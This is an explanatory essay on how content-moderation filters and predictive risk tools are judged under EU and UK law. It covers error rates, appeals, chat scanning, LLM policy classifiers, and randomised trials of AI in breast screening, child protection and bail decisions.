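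Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform isn't liable for a user's post as long as it doesn't know the post is illegal, but it must act quickly once it does. Article 8 prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. Article 14 requires platforms to apply their own terms with due regard to users' rights.

Leaving up an illegal post and removing a lawful one both matter in law, but they have different consequences for the platform. It can become liable for the harm if it leaves up an illegal post that somebody has reported, while removing a lawful post usually leads to a complaint from the author. A platform that weighs errors by its own expected losses will therefore remove posts even when the classifier gives them a low score for illegality.

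### What a "violates policy" label records

Content filters are usually trained on moderators' judgments of whether a post broke the platform's terms, which are a contract, not law. Suppose that out of 10,000 posts, 100 are illegal and 400 break the terms, including 60 of the illegal ones. A model that predicted breaches of the terms perfectly would flag 400 posts, with 15% precision and 60% recall for illegality. The 340 lawful posts it flagged might be spam or nudity, which a platform may choose to ban. The 40 illegal posts it missed might be false accusations against local businesses, which moderators cannot check.

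Platforms have practical reasons to train classifiers on their terms of service. The same terms can apply in every country, and moderators can learn them without legal training. But Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to tell the user whether it restricted a post because of the law or because of its terms. If the platform kept this distinction in its training data, it could train a separate classifier for each ground. The legal labels would still miss some illegal posts, because when a post breaks both the law and the terms, the platform would probably cite its terms, which are easier to defend.

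Legality also depends on facts that the post doesn't contain. If 100 accounts upload the same clip of a terrorist attack, 70 to praise the attack and 30 to report on it, a model that receives only the clip has to give all 100 uploads the same score. Even if that score is a perfectly calibrated 0.7, the platform must either remove 30 news reports or leave up 70 pieces of propaganda. Captions and account histories would help to separate them. Other facts, such as whether the person in an intimate photo consented to its publication, may not appear anywhere on the platform.

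A label can also capture things that have nothing to do with harm. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, cite criticism that measures of "toxicity" partly reflect dialect and genre. They propose comparing each text with a rewritten version that keeps its topic and style but loses the quality being measured:

corrected score = score of the original − score of the neutral version

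If a post in dialect scores 0.70 for hostility and a friendly version in the same dialect scores 0.60, only 0.10 of the score comes from hostility. Li and colleagues designed this comparison for social science research, where a researcher can check the rewritten texts. A platform would need a language model to rewrite millions of posts, and that model might change the dialect along with the hostility.

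### The EU Court on upload filters

In a copyright case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered how well a filter must separate lawful from unlawful posts. *Implementation of Art. 17 DSM Directive into German National Law* (Waiblinger and Pukas, 2022) explains that Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes services such as YouTube and Vimeo responsible for what users upload. A platform without a licence avoids liability only if it has made its best efforts to obtain one and to block works that rightholders have identified, and if it promptly removes reported works and tries to keep them from returning. Poland asked the court to annul the blocking duties, arguing that platforms could meet them only with automatic filters, which might stop lawful speech before anyone saw it.

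The CJEU's *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022) rejected the challenge. According to the digital rights group EFF, the Court acknowledged that the duties in effect require automatic recognition tools. It held that they limit freedom of expression, but that the directive contains enough safeguards to justify the limit:

- Platforms must make their best efforts to block infringing works, but their measures must not prevent lawful uploads. The first is a duty to try and the second a duty to achieve a result.
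- Users may upload parody and pastiche, and platforms must inform them of this, as *Court of Justice of the EU* (2022) sets out.
- A platform has to block a work only after the rightholder has supplied the necessary information about it. It need not block an upload if it would have to make its own independent assessment to establish that the upload is unlawful.
- Users can complain, and a person must review the decision.

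The Court added that a filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would be incompatible with freedom of expression, according to a CJEU press release.

An engineer can't turn "adequately" into a threshold. A strict duty of result would allow no false positives, which no filter can guarantee, while "adequately" suggests that some are tolerable. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, notes that the Court's Advocate General proposed criteria for presuming an upload lawful but that the Court gave none. Quintais (2022), in *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights*, suggests that the judgment could also influence platform regulation beyond copyright.

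The ruling exposes a weakness in the usual filter, which compares each upload with a database of protected works. The comparison can show that a video contains 30 seconds of a film, but not whether the uploader is pirating the film or reviewing it.

### Germany's numerical limits

Germany wrote criteria into law before the Court ruled, in an Act on the copyright liability of platforms that came into force on 1 August 2021. The government's draft, *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), contained a part on uses "presumably authorised by law", with separate sections on minor uses and on uploads that users flag as lawful.

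The presumption applies to an upload that uses less than half of somebody else's work and combines it with other material. Images are an exception and may appear whole. The use must also be minor, or the uploader must flag it as legally permitted, for example as a parody. A use is minor if it earns the uploader little or nothing and stays within these limits:

| Type of work | Limit |
|---|---|
| Film or video | 15 seconds |
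| Soundtrack | 15 seconds |
| Text | 160 characters |
| Photograph or graphic | 125 kilobytes |

The platform generally has to leave such an upload online until it has dealt with any complaint from the rightholder, and it must pay for minor uses.

A hypothetical example shows how the rules replace one kind of error with another. Suppose 1,000 uploads match films in a filter's database, of which 700 infringe copyright and 300 are lawful reviews and parodies. Sixty of the infringing uploads and 250 of the lawful ones count as minor. Uploaders flag 100 of the remaining infringing videos and 40 of the remaining lawful ones as permitted.

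| Rule | Lawful uploads blocked | Infringing uploads left online |
|---|---|---|
| Block every match | 300 | 0 |
| Allow minor uses | 50 | 60 |
| Allow minor uses and flagged uploads | 10 | 160 |

Platforms can check the limits automatically before publication, and users can know in advance what will pass. The presumption keeps a video online, rather than offline, while its case is uncertain, so the rightholder bears the risk of waiting for a decision instead of the uploader. The flag lets uploaders supply missing context, since they are the most likely to know the purpose of the upload, although they may lie.

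The length of a clip is still a poor measure of whether its use is lawful. A 14-second clip of the only goal may contain much of the value of a football broadcast, while a critic may need 40 seconds of a film to discuss how a scene works. File size is an even weaker proxy, because the same photograph might take up two megabytes on the camera and 100 kilobytes after an app compresses it. The approach also doesn't extend easily to other kinds of illegal content, since a threat can be far shorter than 160 characters.

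### Error rates and appeals under the DSA

The DSA sets no maximum error rate for automated content moderation, but Article 15 requires platforms that use it to publish its precise purposes, indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, and the safeguards applied. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break accuracy down by official EU language. An average across languages could hide a filter that works well in English but badly in Maltese. Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), for example, covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube in the second half of 2024. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect their figures according to a common template, which makes later reports easier to compare.

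The Act doesn't define "rate of error", so the figure depends on which denominator a platform chooses. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts in six months, 80,000 of them wrongly, and users published a billion acceptable posts in that time. Then 8% of its removals were wrong, but it removed only 0.008% of acceptable posts. The platform could call either figure its error rate, and neither includes the harmful posts that its filter missed.

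A platform must also decide what counts as a mistake. If its reviewers check removals against its terms, they will count the removal of a lawful post as correct whenever the terms ban the post. The resulting error rate doesn't measure how much lawful speech the filter removes.

Reversals on appeal are a second source of evidence. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not rely on automation alone to decide complaints. Under Article 21, users can also go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. If users appeal against 30,000 of the million removals and the platform reverses 9,000, the reversal rate is 30% of appeals but only 0.9% of removals. The first figure probably overstates the filter's error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, while the second understates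 it, because many people never appeal. In this example, where 80,000 removals were wrong, the appeals corrected about one mistake in nine.

Changes in the reversal rate are also hard to interpret. If a platform replaces a long complaint form with a single button, more people with weak cases may appeal, and the rate may fall even though the filter has not changed. A platform may also restore a post because its policy has changed since the removal. Reviewing a random sample of removals avoids most of these problems. If trained reviewers examined 1,000 removals chosen at random and found 80 mistakes, the platform could estimate with 95% confidence that between about 6.3% and 9.7% of its removals were wrong. It would need a separate sample of posts left online to estimate how many posts the filter should have removed but missed.

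The DSA has only recently begun to produce such data. The European Commission described its November 2025 report as coming at an early stage, 18 months after the Act began to apply in full. The law required the report to examine which services the Act covers and how it fits with other EU laws, but not to assess how accurately platforms moderate content.

Very large platforms must also assess systemic risks at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, and reduce them. This duty is closer to the law's purpose than an error rate is. Suppose a filter removes 990 of 1,000 illegal posts after about 100 views each, but the ten it misses get five million views in total. Its recall is 99%, so an engineer who trained it with the same loss for every post would see almost nothing wrong, even though the ten missed posts account for 98% of all views of illegal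 content.

### The British test for illegal content

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 goes further than the DSA in specifying how a platform should judge legality. Section 192 requires the platform to treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the person's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. The platform must consider all relevant information that is reasonably available. How much information is reasonably available depends partly on the platform's size and on whether people or automated systems make the judgement. The duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025, and the regulator Ofcom enforces them.

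The Act's "reasonable grounds" test gives a developer a better description of the target than "illegal" does, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. A post that offers "snow, delivered tonight" might come from a drug dealer or from a company that supplies film sets. The Act doesn't specify whether a classifier score of 0.6 for that post amounts to reasonable grounds. It does give developers a reason to include more than the post itself in the classifier's input, because the account's other posts are usually available and may make the meaning obvious.

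Platforms that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal material, such as pornography and posts that promote eating disorders, so the correct decision depends on the viewer as well as the post. If a classifier recognises 90% of such posts and an age check recognises 90% of children, and their errors are independent, the platform blocks only 81% of the views it should prevent.

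### EU rules on scanning for child abuse material

EU privacy law normally stops messaging and webmail providers from inspecting private communications. From 2021, a temporary exemption allowed them to scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. It lapsed on 3 April 2026 because lawmakers couldn't agree on an extension, and the Council gave final approval to a replacement on 23 July, according to the CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). The new exemption runs until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that it doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal.

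The exemption covers three detection tasks of very different difficulty. To find known images, a provider calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each file and compares it with the hashes of images that an expert organisation has already verified. The legal judgement comes before the scan, and context matters little because such an image is illegal in almost any setting. To find new images, a classifier has to assess material that nobody has reviewed. To find grooming, in which an adult approaches a child intending to abuse them, a classifier has to infer intent from a conversation.

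The law restricts what a classifier may use to detect grooming. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), tools that scan text must detect suspicious patterns without being able to deduce the substance of the messages. They must rely on objective risk factors, such as a difference in age and the likely involvement of a child. Both factors can also be present in harmless conversations, such as when an uncle messages his niece about her birthday.

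The regulation deals with this partly through human review. A person has to confirm any suspected new image or grooming before the provider reports it to the police or a child-protection organisation, but the provider can report matches to known images without this step. Providers must limit errors as far as possible, correct their consequences without delay and publish the number and ratio of false positives for each technology. The first reports are due in early 2027. The required figures don't include missed abuse, so a provider that searched for very little could publish a very low false-positive rate.

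The number of reports is not a reliable substitute for recall. *Immediate child protection online is essential*, a statement from the centre-right EPP Group in the European Parliament, claims that up to 55,000 reports of abuse a day went missing while the rules had lapsed. But the group was arguing for the new exemption, and reports can include duplicates and false alarms. A Commission report on the earlier exemption, published by the Council of the European Union, draws on data from providers and member states. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a representative of the German civil-rights group Digitale Gesellschaft says the Commission report does not clearly show whether mass scanning is proportionate.

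Lawmakers were still negotiating permanent rules at the start of December 2026, and much of the dispute was about which targets to allow. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* describes a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. According to the cable, at least nine governments wanted to let providers search voluntarily for all three targets, several others wanted to exclude grooming, and some wanted to allow searches only for known images. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the Parliament insisted that searches target particular users and have a judge's approval. The Parliament would also limit searches to known images, according to the cable.

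Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, but Ireland, which chairs the talks for the member states, has proposed removing the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow providers to scan messages on people's phones before encryption. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse images, told the Irish government that children would be at risk unless the sides agreed "without delay" (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The talks are due to end on 8 December. If they fail,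 the temporary exemption stays in force until April 2028.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional filter learns a policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy can take weeks. If a platform decides to allow nudity in posts about breast cancer, moderators have to relabel old posts and engineers have to train a new version. Some newer classifiers instead receive the written policy with each post and decide whether the post breaks it, so a change takes effect as soon as someone edits the text. Developers call this "policy as prompt".

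In October 2025, OpenAI released two downloadable models of this kind, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which return a verdict and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate for complex risks, and that the reasoning takes extra time and computing power. A platform could therefore use a small, fast filter to select doubtful posts and send only those to one of these larger models.

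The written policy leaves gaps that the model has to fill. Unlike the legal standards that Nay tested, a platform's own rule against "glorifying" violence has no history of court decisions to explain it. With a conventional filter, moderators fill the gaps by labeling examples, which an auditor can inspect. A policy-reading model fills them with what it learned in training, which its supplier may change in the next version. If an update changed the decision on 0.5% of posts at a platform that classifies ten million a day, 50,000 posts a day would be classified differently under the same policy.

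*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which language models judging text often applied their own idea of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and mixed up separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. A moderation model with the same faults might remove rude criticism of a politician under a rule against threats. Its written explanation could still sound convincing because it would refer to the rule.

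Chehbouni and colleagues also question the usual way of checking a model, which is to compare its judgments with people's. Those people often worked from vague instructions, and on tasks where they disagree among themselves, the model's agreement with them can look artificially high. Most of this evidence is about the quality of summaries and other generated text, and it comes from older models than the ones platforms can use now. Newer models may well follow definitions more closely, but a platform has to test them on its own policy to find out.

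### Whether a verdict changes when it should

Most tests of such models check only whether they are consistent, for instance whether they give the same verdict after a change in formatting. In August 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, added the opposite check. They measured two quantities:

S = share of edits that keep the meaning after which the verdict stays the same

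R = share of edits that change the meaning after which the verdict changes

Chen and colleagues insist on reporting S and R separately because a model can average 50% across the two without taking meaning into account. A model that approves everything has an S of 100% and an R of 0%, while one that reverses its verdict after every edit has an S of 0% and an R of 100%.

Researchers tested whether language models detect when a scientific claim has been edited to go beyond its evidence, for example by extending a finding from one river basin to all basins or deleting the word "may". One model wrote the edits, a model from a different family checked them, and three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim stronger or broader than the evidence allowed. The final set contained 246 edits that changed the meaning and 96 that didn't. Seven other models then graded the claims,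 and the researchers set each model's threshold so that S was at least 90%. The table below shows some of the results.

| Model | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| Average of all seven | 94.5% | 31.9% |

The average model therefore kept its verdict after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed it. The models reacted to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". That difference could matter to a platform because a single word can separate a prediction of violence from a threat.

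Chen and colleagues also suggest why earlier tests missed the problem. They trained simple predictors on surface features alone, such as length and punctuation, and tested them on four public collections in which each label records the better of two answers. The predictors chose the labelled answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Moderation data could have the same flaw. If most posts that moderators removed contained a slur, a model could match most of their decisions by detecting slurs, but it would misclassify posts that quote a slur to condemn it.

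These results don't give an error rate for content moderation. The models were mostly small and cheap, the claims were scientific, and a model may detect a change without moving its grade enough to cross the threshold. The researchers also edited only the text and kept the criterion fixed, so they didn't test whether a model responds to changes to the criterion, which is the main appeal of a classifier that reads a policy.

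A platform could test whether a model follows its policy by editing the policy. It might have the model judge 100 posts that quote a slur to condemn it, first under a rule that bans every use of the word and then under one that allows condemnation. A model that follows the policy should remove all 100 the first time and none the second. If only 40 verdicts change, the model is deciding the other 60 posts the same way under both rules. The platform should also reword the policy without changing its meaning, and run the same posts twice under identical instructions, to see how many verdicts change even though the rule's meaning has not.

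Such a test works only for posts where the policy is clear, so it can't show how the model should treat borderline cases. To cover those too, the platform could adapt a suggestion from Li and colleagues and keep a set of clearly violating, clearly acceptable and borderline posts, with its own experts' verdicts and reasons. It could test the model on this set again whenever it edits the policy or the supplier updates the model. If the review took two days, a new rule would no longer take effect within the hour, but it would still do so much sooner than with a filter that requires moderators to relabel examples.

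## Whether acting on the classifier protects anyone

Even a filter that follows its policy perfectly protects people only if removing a post reduces the harm it does. Someone whose threat is removed may post it on another platform. Correct predictions don't guarantee less harm in banks, courts and hospitals either, and precision and recall don't measure how much harm is prevented by acting on them.

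### Why a correct prediction may not reduce harm

Sometimes a prediction is right, but the action that follows it doesn't work. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a student who has a high risk of dropping out because she plans to move to another city. Extra tutoring will do little to keep her.

The action can also change the outcome the model predicts. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a higher bail amount can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. They also describe an algorithm that rated hospital patients with asthma as less likely than others to be readmitted. Hospitals sent these patients to intensive care more often, and the better care lowered their risk. If a hospital stopped sending them to intensive care because their scores were low, it would take away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

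In other cases the harm moves elsewhere. If a bank closes a launderer's account and he opens one at another bank, the first bank's figures improve, but the same dirty money enters the financial system.

What matters is the difference in harm with and without the action. For a person with characteristics x, it is

benefit(x) = P(harm | x, no action) − P(harm | x, action)

A risk score estimates only the first term. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person, because each person either receives the action or doesn't. Total protection is the sum of the benefits to everyone the organisation acts on, minus any harm the action causes or moves to others.

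Suppose a hospital can send a nurse to visit two of four patients after they go home, to prevent emergency readmissions.

| Patient | Risk without visits | Risk with visits | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 3 | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| 4 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

Ranking by risk selects patients 1 and 2 and prevents 0.15 readmissions on average. Ranking by benefit selects patients 3 and 4 and prevents 0.40. Choosing patients at random would prevent 0.275, so here a perfectly accurate risk score does worse than chance. Patient 1 may be too ill for visits to help much, while patient 3 may only need someone to check that he takes his tablets.

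Risk scores do better on real data. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examined five datasets and found that, in most of them, people at higher risk tended to benefit more. One reason is that an action can't reduce a 2% risk by more than two percentage points. Ranking people by their estimated benefit had mixed success at best. Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because it requires data on similar people who did and didn't receive the action.

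Estimates of benefit help only if staff use them. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which a tool suggested the employment programme with the greatest estimated benefit for each jobseeker, but caseworkers largely ignored it. An organisation without good data on benefits may therefore do reasonably well with a risk score, as long as it checks that its action helps the people with the highest scores.

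Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, explain the difference between risk and benefit by dividing defendants into four types.

| Type | Rearrested if released without cash bail | Rearrested if the judge sets cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A risk score estimates the chance that a defendant is preventable or hopeless. The benefit of setting bail is the share of preventable defendants minus the share of backlash defendants. Suppose one group is 25% preventable and 5% hopeless, and another is 5% preventable, 25% hopeless and 5% backlash. Everyone else is safe. Both groups have a 30% risk, but setting bail for everyone would prevent 25 rearrests per 100 people in the first group and, on balance, none in the second.

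### Seven objections to predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for machine learning that predicts a person's future outcome and guides a decision about them. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 potential examples and studied eight of the most consequential. These include COMPAS, the Allegheny child-welfare tool, Upstart's credit model, the health-spending algorithm, and tools for hiring, school dropout, suicide risk and life insurance. They raise seven objections to predictive optimization.

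| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | The student who plans to move away |
| The target variable differs from what matters | An employer treats staying for a year as a measure of a flight attendant's performance |
| The training data differ from the place of use | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
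| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Adjusting the algorithm can't cure unequal performance between groups | Equalising one error rate leaves the causes of the inequality in place |
| A real chance to contest decisions costs time and money | A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and those affected had no recourse |
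| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age, which gave them less reason to look after their kidneys |

They conclude that predictive optimization "fails on its own terms", meaning that it does not deliver what its developers promise, which is usually accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They leave aside wider questions, such as whether the criminal justice system needs an overhaul.

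Wang and colleagues also argue that developers can't fix the faults without giving up what makes the product attractive. To find out whether a decision helps people, a developer has to run an experiment and perhaps wait years to see whether loans are repaid, so it can no longer sell a product that works anywhere immediately. Proper appeals require staff to explain decisions and correct mistakes, which uses up much of the saving from automation. They therefore want such systems to count as illegitimate unless the developer can justify them, and they provide 27 questions for the developer to answer.

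The argument covers only some of the classifiers that serve protective laws. A credit score fits the definition because it predicts default. Most money-laundering monitors and content filters don't, because they learn to copy past decisions by analysts and moderators. Wang and colleagues call this "automating judgment" and note that it inherits most of the faults of the people it copies.

They report concrete or partial evidence for all 56 combinations of system and objection. For the life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven objections is partial, meaning that it comes from a closely related system or their own analysis. They attribute such gaps to secretive developers and a lack of published research. This shows that the faults are widespread, but not how serious each one is or whether the decisions these systems replaced were any better.

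The main reply is that people who decide without a model have many of the same faults. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. A judge who sets bail without a score seldom learns whether the bail made a difference.

People aren't clearly better at prediction either. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people recruited online to predict which defendants would reoffend within two years. Their average accuracy was 62%, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The paper reports similar results when the experiment was repeated under the same conditions, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The limits of prediction are therefore at least as strong an objection to relying on an unaided judge as to relying on a model.

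This reply is less effective against the objection about contesting decisions. A defendant's lawyer can argue with a judge, and different judges make different mistakes, but one vendor's model can repeat the same mistake in every court that uses it.

There are also alternatives to a classifier other than human judgement. Wang and colleagues suggest simple eligibility categories, or a lottery among qualified applicants when places are scarce, although they doubt that a lottery would suit bail decisions. They reasonably demand that developers justify their systems, and the most convincing justification would be a trial that compares harm with and without the model.

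### AI support in breast screening

The largest such trial in health care took place in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard practice. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and it also marked suspicious areas.

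The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This rate is closer to the purpose of screening than agreement with a radiologist would be, since women with interval cancers went home from screening without a diagnosis and later received one.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
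|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Interval cancers fell by 12%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse than standard practice, and it met that aim. The news service ecancer went further in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, saying that the technology reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

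The counts behind these rates show how detection could improve much more than the main outcome. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The two sensitivities then imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 263 without. So screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so might have appeared only at the next screening or later, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused illness, so finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Only longer follow-up, including deaths, can show how many there were of each kind.

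The trial is still good evidence for using the system. The system reduced the radiologists' workload without increasing false alarms, and the results make a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. The trial is weaker evidence that the system itself protects women from harm.

### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found a clearer effect on harm. In a randomised trial with 4,681 cases, child protection workers decided which reports to investigate, some with real-time support from an algorithm. In the February 2026 version of the study, access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The benefits were greatest among disadvantaged groups, and the agency investigated or monitored Black children less when workers had the algorithm.

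Hospital admissions are a fairer test of the tool than removals from home, because the agency's investigations lead to removals. The workers directed more of their investigations towards children at greater risk of harm. This result counts against a blanket rejection of predictive tools in child protection, but it doesn't show that another county with a different tool would see the same benefit.

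### A pretrial score in Wisconsin and Utah

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Each area then uses its own framework to turn the scores into a bail recommendation.

Dane County in Wisconsin tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 by giving it to court officials in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that seeing the PSA changed officials' decisions modestly. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, officials released 45% without requiring payment when they saw the PSA and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new offence, compared with 27%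 in the other group. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA may have separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly, since people with different scores missed court dates at similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay it.

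The second explanation could almost account for the result by itself. In the group with a score of 5, the PSA led officials to set bail for 13 more defendants in every 100. If bail would deter 5% of those additional defendants, it would deter 0.65% of the group (0.13 × 0.05). A trial would need tens of thousands of defendants to detect a change that small. A more accurate score would help only if it identified the few people bail would deter, which a prediction of risk isn't designed to do.

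*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data from the same county to test whether the PSA at least made the judge's decisions more accurate. A decision counts as correct if the judge sets bail for someone who would offend if released without it, or releases someone who wouldn't. Nobody can see how the people who had to pay bail would have behaved without it, but random assignment makes it possible to measure the change in errors.

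Suppose a judge decides on two random groups of 1,000 defendants and sees the score for only one group. Without the score, she releases 700 people and 100 of them reoffend. With it, she releases 720 and 110 reoffend. The two groups should contain about the same number of potential reoffenders, whatever that number is. If she released ten more of them with the score, she set bail for ten fewer. Since she set bail for 20 fewer people in all, the other ten were people who wouldn't have reoffended. She made ten more misses and ten fewer false alarms, so her error rate didn't change.

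In general, if ℓ is the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss,

change in cost = (1 + ℓ) × change in misses − ℓ × change in releases

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) derives this version of the result, which needs only figures a court can observe. With ℓ = 2, the example gives 3 × 10 − 2 × 20 = −10, so the score would be an improvement for anyone who thinks needless bail is twice as bad as a missed offence. D'Amour points out that a lender could use the same method to weigh the harm to reliable applicants it refuses, which it might otherwise ignore.

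Across 1,891 first arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not significantly change the judge's errors. Following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have led to needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though the model dated from 2024 or earlier.

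In the latest trial, held in four Utah counties, Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests in which judges decided from written files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the same documents, including the police officer's sworn account of each arrest, so they could adjust for what the judge knew.

The Utah judges were much stricter than the PSA, whereas the Wisconsin judge was more lenient. Seeing the PSA made the Utah judges release more people without cash bail, about 24% compared with 18%. The published rearrest rates for each kind of decision imply overall rates of about 17% with the PSA and 16% without it, a difference well within the range of chance.

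Where the PSA recommended release but the judge didn't see the recommendation, police rearrested 9.8% of the people she released and 14.0% of those for whom she set cash bail. She may have set bail for people who were already more dangerous, so simply comparing the two groups would have been a misleading way to measure bail's effect on crime.

Imai and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the PSA under many combinations of three values: the harm of bail, the harm of a new crime by someone on bail, and how much a judge should regret setting bail for someone who would have behaved well anyway. The greater the harm assigned to bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better. For some combinations, the data didn't favour either side. A court therefore has to decide how much needless bail matters before it can say whether the PSA helped.

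They propose replacing risk scores with "triage scores", which would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each of the four types, but they haven't built one. Courts can't observe a defendant's type, so a triage score would depend on strong assumptions as well as good data.

### How people adapt to a known rule

Trials usually cover the period soon after an organisation introduces a model, but people may later change their behaviour to get a better score. Whether this undermines the model depends on what they change. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. If the model uses neighbourhood, some families will move to richer areas, and their children will get licences without becoming safer drivers. Neighbourhood then predicts risk less accurately than it did in the training data. If the model instead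 used hours of supervised practice, teenagers who practised more would probably become safer, and the change would serve the rule's purpose.

Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters set out the standard model of such behaviour in *Strategic Classification* (2016). An institution first publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. A person with features x can then change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). If acceptance is worth v, the person chooses the x′ that maximises

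v × f(x′) − c(x, x′)

The institution knows that people will do this. It chooses the rule that gives the right answer for as many people as possible, judged by their original features.

Suppose a programme wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 60. Acceptance is worth 10 units to each person, and raising the visible score by one point takes one unit without changing anything else about them. If the programme sets its threshold at 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can get in. If it sets the threshold at 70, only people with a true score of at least 60 find it worthwhile to reach it, and the programme makes no mistakes.

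Hardt and his co-authors proved that an institution can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of cost functions, but that the problem is computationally hard for cost functions in general. They also assumed that the institution knows what each change costs people, which a real institution could only estimate.

Smitha Milli and colleagues later showed in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that an institution that protects its accuracy in this way increases the burden on people who deserve to be accepted. In the example, a person with a true score of 60 was always entitled to a place but now has to spend 10 units to get it. The burden can also be unequal, as Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan found in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019). If members of a poorer group have to spend two units per point instead of one,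 they can raise their scores by only five points. Those with true scores from 60 to just under 65 are then refused, although they qualify.

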